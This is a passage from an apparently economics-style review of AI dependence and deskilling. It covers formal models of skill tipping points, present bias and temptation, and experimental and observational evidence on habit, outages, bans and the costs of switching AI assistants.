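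The share of work a person delegates must lie between 0 and 1, whereas the smoking model has no upper limit. With an exactly quadratic F, a smoker could therefore have a tipping point but no stable level of heavy smoking beyond it. In the delegation model, the limits at 0 and 1 provide the stable levels.

### A tipping point in numbers

Take β = 0, γ = 0.5, κ = 0.1, σ = 0.3 and S̄ = 1, all invented. With β at 0, skill is no use at all in delegated work. Someone who delegates everything produces α − 0.5, and a fully skilled person who works alone produces 1. Becker and Murphy's B, which is negative when a steady state is unstable, is

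B = κ(σ + κ) − (σ + 2κ)(1 − β)κS̄/(2γ) = 0.04 − 0.05 = −0.01

So there is a tipping point, where skill stays constant and the gain from delegating slightly more equals the loss. Skill stays constant when S = 1 − u. An extra unit of skill then adds S to output each year, which is worth S/(σ + κ), or 2.5S, in total. Delegating slightly more gains α − S − u now and loses κ times 2.5S, or S/4, through reduced skill. Since S + u = 1, the gain is α − 1, so the tipping point is at a skill of 4(α − 1). This lies between 0 and 1 when α is between 1 and 1.25.

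If α is 1.125, the tipping point is 0.5. A person who starts with a skill of 0.6 delegates 36% of her work at first, then gradually takes it back until she does everything herself and produces 1. An otherwise identical person who starts at 0.4 delegates 64% at first and eventually everything, which leaves her producing 0.625. Change is very slow near the tipping point, and the second person takes about 35 years to reach full delegation.

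Delegating is the better choice for her. A complete novice who works unaided produces 1 − e^(−0.1t) after t years, which at her discount rate is worth about 0.83 over her lifetime. If she delegates everything from the start, she gets 0.625 a year, worth about 2.08. But for a novice with a discount rate σ of 0.05, learning is worth about 13.3 and delegating about 12.5, so she learns. When people are that patient, there is no tipping point and everyone ends up fully skilled. If people ignored the future completely, they would all end up delegating everything, even the experts, though an expert would take about 70 years to get there.

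A better AI moves the tipping point upward. Once α passes 1.25, even experts with σ at 0.3 start to delegate. At α = 1.3, an expert first hands over about 8% of her work, and her output rises by 2%. After four years her output has fallen below its old level, and after about forty she delegates everything and produces 0.8. Her gain in lifetime value is roughly a third of one percent. Nobody has misled or forced her, and she would never want to change her plan.

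This path is also hard to reverse. Suppose the AI company later raises its fee enough to bring α back down to 1.125. A fully skilled person wouldn't use AI at that price, but someone who had been delegating for 33 years or more would have a skill below 0.5 and would carry on to full delegation. She could still relearn, but she wouldn't think the skill was worth the early years of poor work.

An employer can push a worker across the tipping point too. With α at 1.125, a worker with a skill of 0.55 and a σ of 0.3 would return to doing her own work. But if a manager with a σ of 0.4 decides for her, the tipping point rises to 0.625 and she ends up with no skill. Caosun and Aral prove a general version of this result. It is perhaps their most worrying one, because a small difference in patience can determine whether a worker keeps her skill or loses it.

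Caosun and Aral's own numerical example of a split between workers doesn't hold up, however. The formula for how fast people move away from a tipping point contains the square root of σ² + 4B, which is real only if γ(σ + 2κ) is at least 2κS̄(1 − β). The two sides are 0.25 and 0.2 in the example above, but 0.3 and 0.7 in theirs, so the formula doesn't apply there and one has to compare the competing plans directly.

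Caosun and Aral put their tipping point at a skill of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is where people would divide if they ignored how delegating affects their future skill. A novice who looks ahead would choose to learn, because she would get a payoff of 25 from learning unaided and 15 from delegating everything. Everyone else who looks ahead would also learn. A lasting split between forward-looking workers would occur only if they were less patient, or the AI were more productive, than this example assumes.

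### Other ways to model skill

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models learners who have no foresight. They delegate more when AI has been outperforming them and less when it hasn't, and their skill grows with practice and fades without it. If a learner delegates a fixed share of tasks, her skill settles at the same level wherever she started. With the paper's default values, that level is 0.54 out of 1 for someone who delegates 30% of tasks.

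When the share of work delegated responds to performance, learners end up either fully skilled and working alone or with no skill and delegating everything. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to no skill. So here too a tipping point doesn't require foresight, although Huang and Vishnoi's equations have no stable state between the two extremes.

A person can also stop trying without formally handing anything over. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to make and build skill through that effort. Because each unit of effort is equally burdensome, a person aims for a certain total of effort and AI help combined, and each unit of AI help replaces one unit of effort. Better AI never lowers productivity at a given skill level, but it can lower average productivity in the long run by moving people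 to lower skill levels. The paper also shows that people can divide into high-skill and low-skill groups when the AI is unreliable and some people judge its output better than others.

Caosun and Aral treat work as uniform, so only the amount a person delegates matters. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) give their worker different kinds of task at random. On an instructive task, an unskilled worker earns 15 by delegating and 10 by doing it herself, but doing it herself gives her a 30% chance of becoming skilled. On a repetitive task, she earns 14 by delegating and 9 by doing it herself, which gives her only a 5% chance of becoming skilled. A skilled worker earns 100 on novel problems, which the AI can't solve. With these illustrative numbers, her best plan is to practise on the instructive tasks and delegate the repetitive ones. On that reasoning,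 Ruth could hand over her route to work and her expense forms but still draft the awkward emails herself.

The equation for skill matters as much as the choice of tasks. Caosun and Aral assume that skill always comes back with practice, so all the workers in their model would regain their skill if AI disappeared. Workers stay deskilled only because they or their managers prefer to keep delegating.

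Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, put the tipping point into the growth of skill itself. In Battu's model people need some skill to gain more, because they learn from mentors, established routines and what they already know. Below a certain level, capacity keeps shrinking even after people stop using AI. With Battu's illustrative values, capacity runs from 0 to 1 and so does the intensity of AI assistance:

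| AI assistance | Tipping point | Stable high level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Above about 0.58, the high level disappears and capacity declines toward zero from any starting point. With no AI, the tipping point is so low that capacity recovers unless the group has already lost about 95% of it. A society that noticed the decline halfway could still reverse it by cutting back on AI. Permanent loss is more plausible for a craft whose last teachers have retired than for one person who is out of practice.

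All of this assumes that AI takes the place of practice. In Battu's model the effect reverses if AI leads people to explore more, for example by offering competing hypotheses. Caosun and Aral exclude that case, but acknowledge that a programmer who forgets a language may meanwhile become better at designing systems or checking AI's work. They also hold β fixed, though they expect it to fall as users grow familiar with a tool and begin to accept its output passively. If it does, a worker's β could start above 1, where skill loss corrects itself, and fall below 1, where skill loss leads to further loss, even if the software stays the same.

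## What if people misjudge the future or cannot resist the easy option?

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who chooses for herself is never worse off over her lifetime for having AI, because she foresees the loss of skill and keeps to her plan. Real people don't reliably do either. Experiments from 2026 show that people overestimate how much time AI saves and underestimate how often they will use it. There is good evidence that people lack self-control with social media, but the evidence for AI is still limited. The difference between misjudging AI and lacking self-control matters because facts alone may not help someone who can't keep to her plans.

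### Plans that people break

Present bias means giving extra weight to immediate payoffs, so that a person departs from her own earlier plan. Gruber and Kőszegi (2002), in *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, describe it as a higher discount rate between this period and the next than between later periods. Economists usually write it with two parameters, β and δ:

value today = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

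Here u₀ is today's payoff, u₁ is the next period's, and so on. The ordinary discount factor δ shrinks each payoff a little more the later it comes, while β, which is below 1, shrinks everything that isn't immediate. (Both letters meant something else in the models of habit and skill.)

Suppose Ruth has a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. On Sunday she considers a difficult email that she has to send on Monday. Writing it herself would cost her $10 in time and trouble on Monday, and the practice would be worth $15 to her later in the year. On Sunday both amounts lie in the future, so she halves both, sees a net gain of $2.50 and decides to write it. On Monday the $10 is immediate, but she still halves the $15, so she sees a net loss of $2.50 and hands the email to the assistant. She changes her mind without learning anything new, and she could do the same every week for a year.

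If Ruth is naive about her bias, she expects each Sunday's plan to work. If she is sophisticated, she knows it won't, and on Sunday she would pay up to $2.50 to lock Monday's assistant. Someone who keeps to her plans has no reason to pay for a lock, so economists treat willingness to pay for restrictions as a sign of self-control problems. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in 1999 that present bias makes people put off tasks that are unpleasant now and whose benefits come later, and practising a skill is such a task. Their paper *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* applies the idea to habits.

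Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. The predictions about future prices still held, but the policy conclusions changed a great deal. In the revised model, smokers harm themselves, and Gruber and Köszegi estimate that these harms, which they call "internalities", justify a cigarette tax at least a dollar a pack higher.

Caosun and Aral's worker doesn't undervalue future losses, but this bias is easy to add. If skill is worth as much in delegated work as in unaided work, with κ = 0.3, σ = 0.1, and S̄ and γ both 1, an unbiased worker starts to delegate once AI's own contribution, α, exceeds 0.75, the value of the later output she loses by practising less. If she gives later losses only 70% of their proper weight, she starts at 0.525. With α at 0.7, she delegates about 9% of her work, and her lifetime output, valued without the bias, is 9.88 instead of the 10 she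 would have had without AI. She is worse off for having AI whenever α is between 0.525 and 0.975, so a worker can fall into the augmentation trap without a manager. Knowing about her bias wouldn't help in this case, because a lost unit of skill reduces her future output by the same amount whatever she does later, so she would need some way to commit in advance to delegating less.

### Regret and relapse

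A person can keep every plan and still regret a habit if she didn't know how it would affect her. Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos added this possibility to the rational addiction model in *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (1995). Their consumers know that a good is addictive for some people, but not whether it is addictive for them. They learn this by trying it, and some learn too late.

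Suppose a year of heavy delegation is worth $1,000 to anyone, but one person in ten loses skill so quickly that it eventually costs her $6,000. The expected gain is $400, so it makes sense for everyone to try. Nine out of ten are glad they did, but the tenth ends up $5,000 worse off and regrets starting, although she made no mistake given what she knew. Each would have paid up to $500 beforehand for a reliable test of susceptibility. Trying AI is a poor substitute for that test because the harm is hard to notice. A drinker notices a hangover, but Ruth's emails look as good as ever while her ability to write without the assistant declines, and she may not find out until it is down.

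Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, argue that present bias can't explain why addicts abstain for a while, sometimes through painful withdrawal, and then relapse. In their model the brain has a cold mode, in which a person weighs all the consequences correctly, and a hot mode, in which she thinks mostly about the high and always takes the drug. Cues in her surroundings can switch her from cold to hot. She plans in the cold mode, knowing that she may switch. For the drugs they call destructively addictive, the risk of switching grows with past use. If that risk were a constant 5% a day, she would have about a 70% chance of abstaining for a week and a 1% chance for three months.

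Bernheim and Rangel assume that an addict's tastes are the same in the hot and cold modes, so they can treat what she does in the hot mode against her own plan as a mistake and judge policies by whether they prevent it. A tax doesn't help in their idealised economy, though it does in Gruber and Köszegi's. An assistant that offers to draft a reply whenever Ruth opens an email also gives her a cue. But that cue seems unlikely to set off anything like a craving, so the model fits Ruth less well than it fits an addict who goes back to her old neighbourhood.

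### A temptation that costs something even when you resist it

Present bias harms Ruth only if she gives in and delegates. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) assumes that resisting the temptation also takes effort, so AI can hurt even people who never use it.

Their model follows a junior researcher who chooses between two projects in each period. The short-term project pays 1 immediately if it succeeds. The long-term project pays only in the next period, but that payoff is worth G > 1 today. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one succeeds with probability p_N if she works alone and with a higher probability, p_A, if she uses AI. Working alone allows her to become skilled by the next period, but using AI leaves her unskilled.

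Her payoff in each period is

r − k(τ − r)² + the discounted value of next period's payoff

where r is the immediate payoff she can expect from her choice, τ is the highest immediate payoff she could have chosen, and k measures how hard she finds it to resist. (Fudenberg and Levine write α for k.) Because of the square, a temptation twice as large costs four times as much to resist.

In an invented example, p_N = 0.5, p_A = 0.8, G = 1.5 and k = 0.8. Without AI, an unskilled researcher would get 0.5 now from the short-term project. The long-term project is worth 0.75, minus 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2 for the effort of resisting the short-term one. That leaves 0.55, so she does the long-term project. With AI, she would get 0.8 now from the short-term project, and the effort of resisting it rises to 0.8 × 0.8² ≈ 0.51.

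| Her choice | Payoff if AI doesn't exist | Payoff if AI is available |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term project, alone | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Long-term project, alone | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Short-term project, with AI | – | 0.80 |
| Long-term project, with AI | – | 0.69 |

With G held at 1.5, her choice now depends on her patience. If she gives the next period less than 65% of the weight of this one, she does the short-term project with AI and stays unskilled. Fudenberg and Levine call this *discouragement*, because she would have done the long-term project if AI didn't exist. If she is more patient, she works alone to become skilled, but she now prefers the short-term project, at 0.43 against 0.24 for the long-term one. This is *reversal*, in which the availability of AI changes her project and cuts her first-period payoff from 0.55 to 0.43 even though she never uses it.

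A researcher who has less trouble resisting the easy option may instead use AI for the long-term project. If k is 0.3, that is the best choice for anyone who gives the next period less than about 70% weight. She is as ambitious as before, but the AI does the work she would have learned from. Fudenberg and Levine call this *blowing off*. This effect is the closest to ordinary worries about deskilling, and it doesn't require a self-control problem.

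The fourth effect, *encouragement*, instead leads a researcher to become skilled. Skill brings temptation, because a skilled researcher can always get a guaranteed payoff of 1 immediately. Suppose G is 4 and k is 3.7, so that the long-term project is very valuable and temptation is very hard to resist. Without AI, an unskilled researcher gets 1.08 from the long-term project, while a skilled one can do no better than take the immediate 1. She therefore stays unskilled to avoid the temptation. With AI, she can get 0.8 immediately even while unskilled, and this new temptation reduces the most she can get without skill to 0.83. If she is patient enough, she now becomes skilled. She is still worse off than she was without AI, since she learns only because staying unskilled has become less rewarding.

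The reversal depends on the cost of resisting temptation rising with the square of the temptation. If the cost rose in proportion instead, AI would make every unaided option worse by the same amount, which would lower the person's welfare but not change how those options rank. The model also assumes that AI does worse than a skilled person working alone. If AI did better, there would be much less reason to learn. The model does not distinguish between using AI as a tutor and using it as a ghostwriter, though Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that a well-designed AI tutor can improve exam results.

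Fading skill can also make AI attractive to a patient researcher with no self-control problem. If she had a 50% chance of being unskilled in any period, however much she worked alone, AI's advantage in those periods could outweigh what she gained from her skilled periods.

### What people know about their phones

The best example of how to measure such problems comes from social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments, a bonus to measure habit and time limits to measure self-control.

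The bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the first three weeks and 12 minutes a day less for the next three. Using the apps less had reduced their desire to use them, as in Becker and Murphy's model.

The bonus group also knew about the payments three weeks in advance. According to Allcott and colleagues, people who planned ahead fully would have cut back at once by about 16 minutes a day, but the group cut back by only about 2 minutes. When asked, they correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the bonus ended, so they understood the habit but didn't act on that knowledge. This is a problem for the theory of rational addiction, and for anyone who hopes to change the habit just by informing people about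 it.

The other treatment let people set daily limits on each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, just as a sophisticated Ruth would pay for her lock. People were also partly naive. Those who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use.

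Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. Habit roughly doubles that reduction in the long run, because each extra minute of use now leads to about a third of a minute more in the next three weeks. The estimate depends on the assumptions that demand is linear and that the limits removed all temptation.

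Self-control problems vary widely between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) reanalysed the data in *Digital addiction* and reported that these problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimated the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, and stressed that people can overuse a product and still get a lot out of it. They recruited volunteers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic, and their surveys guided participants through setting limits, which probably increased the effect.

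### What people think AI does for them

Most of the 2026 research on AI measures beliefs, not self-control. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 2,691 Americans and 24 small tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or summarising a short text. One group said whether they would do each task alone or with AI, and chose AI 33% of the time. Another group did the tasks with a chatbot available and used it 47% of the time. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. For five of the tasks, almost nobody in the first group expected to use AI, but 21% to 54% of the second group did.

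People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. They judged their own speed well, predicting 99 seconds alone and taking 94. With AI, they predicted 43 seconds but took 86, because they had to write a prompt and read the answer. On the easy tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower.

A little experience with AI made this mistake worse. Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Using AI therefore seems to make people more likely to use it again within a single sitting. The study measured the choice immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts until the next day.

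The tasks took under five minutes, the participants were online survey workers, and the chatbot was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A faster model wouldn't help much, since participants spent most of the time typing and reading, but an assistant that already had the text might. People can also misjudge longer work. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein (2025) in which professional software developers expected AI to speed up their coding, but it slowed them down by 19%.

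Saving effort may matter more to people than saving time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 836 people did small tasks either alone or with AI. Those with AI took about as long as the others but rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone who delegates to save effort may therefore be choosing sensibly even though she is wrong about how much time it saves.

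Accepting a wrong answer is a more serious mistake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times out of five. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

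Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They add that this isn't inherently irrational, since deferring to a better system can be the best policy. The participants had no warning that this chatbot would mislead them, and they may have had good experiences with other chatbots.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the rest. So people could scrutinize the answers more than they usually did, but even the participants with incentives and feedback accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

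### Weak will or poor information?

If Ruth is misinformed, she will change her behaviour once she has the facts, whereas if she has a self-control problem, she may already know them and would choose in advance to restrict herself. The social media experiment found clear signs of self-control problems, because people voluntarily set limits and would give up money to keep them. None of these AI experiments offered people a way to restrict their own use, so they can't show whether anyone wants one.

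The mistaken beliefs about time suggest that people are poorly informed and that using AI more won't correct this on its own. They may need to see their actual times. It is less clear why people used AI more often than predicted. The chatbot was directly below the answer box, so they may have given in to an easy option against their better judgement. But some used it out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had, and the predictions were made by people who didn't do the tasks.

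Fudenberg and Levine cite cognitive surrender as support for treating AI as a temptation, but this stretches the evidence, because someone who follows bad advice may simply believe it. Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, so their result can't distinguish people who didn't know the chatbot was unreliable from people who didn't make the effort to check. An experiment that gave some participants only the feedback and others only the payments would help, and so would one that let people block the chatbot before they saw the puzzles.

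The same approach would work for Ruth. She could start by timing her emails with and without the assistant. If she saw the figures and was happy to go on delegating, she wouldn't need a lock. But if she decided to write her own emails and went back to delegating within days, she might need one, because more figures wouldn't help her.

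## Do people use AI out of habit, and what does it cost them to stop or switch?

Many people rely on AI, but there is only weak evidence that using it makes them want to use it more. In the best experiment so far, several hundred ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks or one day. The two-week group later reported using it less, but their account records didn't clearly confirm this. The effects of switching or stopping are easier to see. Most users move between assistants without much trouble, but giving up AI altogether can leave people with late work, overtime and tasks they no longer know how to do.

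### Why steady use doesn't prove a habit

Ruth used her assistant every day last week and will probably use it every day this week. Last week's use may have made her more inclined to use it now, which economists call state dependence. Or she may like having an assistant and would use it just as much today if she hadn't used it last week. Only state dependence can produce the tipping points described earlier.

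Comparing people's AI use on one day with their use the next can't alone show whether they use it out of habit. Suppose that half the people in one town use AI on 90% of days and the other half on 10% of days, regardless of what they did the day before, so nobody has a habit. Someone who used AI yesterday still has an 82% chance of using it today, and someone who didn't has an 18% chance, because most of yesterday's users were people who use it on 90% of days. In a second town everyone is alike, and using AI yesterday raises the chance of using it today from 18% to 82%. The records of both towns show the same pattern from one day to the next.

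To tell them apart, you could switch off AI in both towns for a day. In the first town, half the people would use it the next day, as usual. In the second, only 18% would use it the next day, 30% the day after and 37% the day after that, and use would take about a week to recover.

Researchers who can't switch anything off have to rely on statistical models. Brunner, Heiss and Schmidt (2026), in *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale*, use one for supermarket shopping, in which the value of a product to a shopper is

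liking − (price sensitivity × price) + (inertia × L)

where L is 1 if she chose the same product last time and 0 if she didn't. The first purchase on record is a problem for such models, because it may already reflect habits that formed before the records began. Ignoring inertia also makes people look less sensitive to price than they are. A shopper who keeps buying the same coffee after its price rises may be devoted to it, or she may not have looked at the shelf. In simulated data, Brunner and colleagues found that demand responded more to price once their model included inertia.

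The cleanest evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to a person's tastes changes how much she uses AI, and researchers can observe what she does after the change ends. Researchers can assign breaks or free access at random, and outages, bans and temporary price cuts sometimes create similar changes. If Ruth gets less done while her assistant is down, that shows she finds it useful, but not that she uses it out of habit. If she does have a habit, the break should weaken it, and she should use the assistant less than before once it comes back. Her use after the outage would still need careful interpretation, because she might use the assistant more for a few days to clear a backlog, which would hide a weakened habit, or less because she had learned that she never needed it for some tasks, such as finding recipes.

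### Browsing records and surveys

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, studied web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They scored each household by how much the sites it visited in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, overlapped with what a chatbot can do. Households that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. Some people were therefore better suited to AI before it was available, and a researcher could easily mistake that kind of lasting difference for habit.

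*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studies a main sample of 1,008 households that began to use ChatGPT regularly. In the first four weeks, they used ordinary search engines more than households that would start later, and then their searches declined. This pattern is consistent with a habit of asking ChatGPT gradually replacing a habit of searching, but the paper makes no causal claim. A household might, for example, take up ChatGPT and search more because someone is looking for a job, then search less once they find one.

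According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, people who signed up at the same time use the product more as time goes on. OpenAI attributes this to better models and the discovery of new uses. A better model would attract even someone who had never used ChatGPT, but people discover new uses partly by using it, so past use leads to more use, which is a mild form of state dependence.

Surveys of dependence on AI tend to find it, but it can be hard to know what they have measured. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed reported often or very often having thoughts or behaviours that suggest habitual use, which they mainly connected with getting routine work done efficiently. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described distress when chatbots were unavailable. Distress isn't the same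 as habit, though, since someone with a deadline could be distressed by an outage on her first day using a chatbot.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed 114 people over more than a year and measured dependence on AI separately from liking it. Their average self-rated dependence rose from 6.01 to 6.87 on a scale from 5 to 20, while they became less motivated to use AI and their feelings about it, both good and bad, grew weaker. This resembles Stigler and Becker's heroin user, who takes more while enjoying it less. But the scores stayed near the bottom of the scale, and both AI and what employers and teachers expected people to do with it changed a lot during that time.

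Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, borrowed a method from research on drugs. They asked 420 people, mostly university students in Bogotá, to choose between using AI for a week and receiving money to go without it. The payment rose in steps from about $2.41 to $24.12, and the amount at which someone switched to the money indicated how much they valued AI. The researchers repeated the exercise for periods of two and four weeks, and with the payment delayed by three months.

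People who valued AI more did not score significantly higher on a dependence scale, on which the average score was about 64 out of 160. So wanting AI and feeling dependent on it may be separate. But the choices were hypothetical, and the answers make little sense as prices. When the money came immediately, the average amount at which people switched to taking it was about half as much for four weeks without AI as for one week. The method also measures how much people want AI at one moment, so it can't show whether past use made them want it.

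### A month with a chatbot and two weeks without

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and this barely changed during the study. If each conversation had made people want a longer one, the average should have risen. This is only weak evidence against a habit, because participants may have seen the conversations as a chore.

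Fang and colleagues also randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. People whose chatbot had an expressive voice used it for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed, so a product's design can affect how long people spend on it. Those who used the chatbot for longer were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, even after allowing for how dependent they had been near the start. Emotional dependence here means feeling distress when separated from the chatbot and a need for it. But people chose how long to use it, so those prone to attachment may have used it more. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who didn't use the chatbot.

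The closest study to switching off AI in a whole town is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, so participants couldn't switch to a rival service in that browser.

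Two weeks after the experiment ended, the 14-day group reported spending less time on AI than the one-day group, by 0.43 of a standard deviation. Lower use after a longer break is a sign of habit. But in the ChatGPT account data that 326 participants shared, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The 14-day group spent 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT in those two weeks than in the two weeks before the experiment, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the longer break had a sizeable lasting effect or none.

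The account data deserve more weight than the self-reports, because someone who has just managed two weeks without AI may like to think she has changed. But the account data cover only ChatGPT, and only the people who agreed to share them. The experiment also left out people who were unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and they might have the strongest habits.

The longer break had clearer effects on people's social lives. Those who took it became less lonely, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment. Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked AI. Someone who starts asking her sister for recipes again may carry on after the break, so an AI habit could weaken partly because an older habit has revived. Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment showed a clearer lasting effect on use.

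### Outages and Italy's ban

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used GitHub records to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. On the first two working days after the ban, Italian developers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a finished version of a program. Their total activity on GitHub didn't change, and releases soon recovered. Developers with no listed organisation showed no effect. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, and used the anonymity network Tor more. Kreitmeir and Raschky think releases fell because people spent time finding ways around the ban.

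Other studies of the ban found mixed effects. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%, and notes that this may be too low because some of them evaded the ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though the effects varied with experience. Investors seem to have expected some harm. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms.

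Output and share prices indicate how much access to ChatGPT was worth, and the rush for workarounds shows that some people wanted it badly. To test for habit, researchers would have to compare Italians' use of ChatGPT after it returned with use in neighbouring countries.

Outages are more frequent than bans. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 AI outages in 2025 and 2026 and matched it with public records of automated cryptocurrency trading. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum network fell to about two thirds of its normal level. It was similarly low two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already running kept trading as usual. These traders evidently depended on AI to write their software but not to run it, and the rebound suggests they had postponed the work.

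Small investors also trade less when ChatGPT is down. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He (2026) estimates that their trading volume falls by 5.6%. Another analysis, described by Singapore Management University, found a fall equal to roughly 10% of average trading volume. However, Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months kept up their faster pace when it went down, perhaps because they had learned from it.

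An outage at one company can also make people look less dependent on AI than they are. If Ruth's assistant fails and she switches to another, her work hardly suffers, but she is still using AI. Zhao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by blocking many services at once.

### Changing provider

If Ruth moved to another company's assistant, she would have to teach it her tone, reconnect it to her bank and calendar, and learn how to phrase requests for it. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that stored memory also gives a company power over its customers, because it can keep everything they tell its assistant, while they forget most of it. Dorri and Zwick imagine a financial adviser that reminds a user that she regretted her impulsive purchases last January. The reminder is useful, but the user can't reconstruct the history without the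 adviser and would lose it if she left.

European data protection law gives people a right to take data they have supplied to one service and move it to another. This makes switching easier, but some difficulties remain. A file of old conversations is useful only if the new assistant can learn from it, and it doesn't include the old assistant's connections to other software. Dorri and Zwick expect stored memory to do less harm where the law enforces portability and deletion, but they present this as a proposition to be tested. There is little evidence on how many people move their history or how well it works when they do.

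There is better evidence on how many assistants people use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Among the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two assistants, and the average was 2.8. The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible. That conclusion is too strong, because someone can try three assistants in an afternoon and still keep years of work in one of them.

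Zou (2026), *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed a more representative sample of 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Yet Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks, so many users seem to choose the tool that suits the job. Users also rated how much habit and switching costs explained their choice. The lowest average rating among any major assistant's users was 3.3 for habit and 2.9 for switching costs. If these ratings ran from 1 to 5, as Zou's ratings of match quality did, inertia has some influence even among the users who rated it lowest on average.

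An employee may have no say in whether to stop using an AI tool or switch to another. Only 28% of people who use a paid version of Microsoft's Copilot pay for it themselves, and an employer or school provides it for the rest. When an employer provides the tool, the cost of switching includes new contracts, retraining and rebuilding software connections, and the employer decides whether to pay it.

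Loyalty to a provider is as hard to interpret as steady use of AI, because people differ in lasting ways. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, out of 5, than people who came to it from a competitor. They see this as a sign of habit, but people who have already left one product may be harder to please. Among Claude's users, 76% rank it as one of the three assistants they trust most, compared with 41% of people who know of it but don't use it. Zou points out that using Claude may raise trust in it, or people who already trust it may be more likely to start using it.

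### Giving up AI altogether

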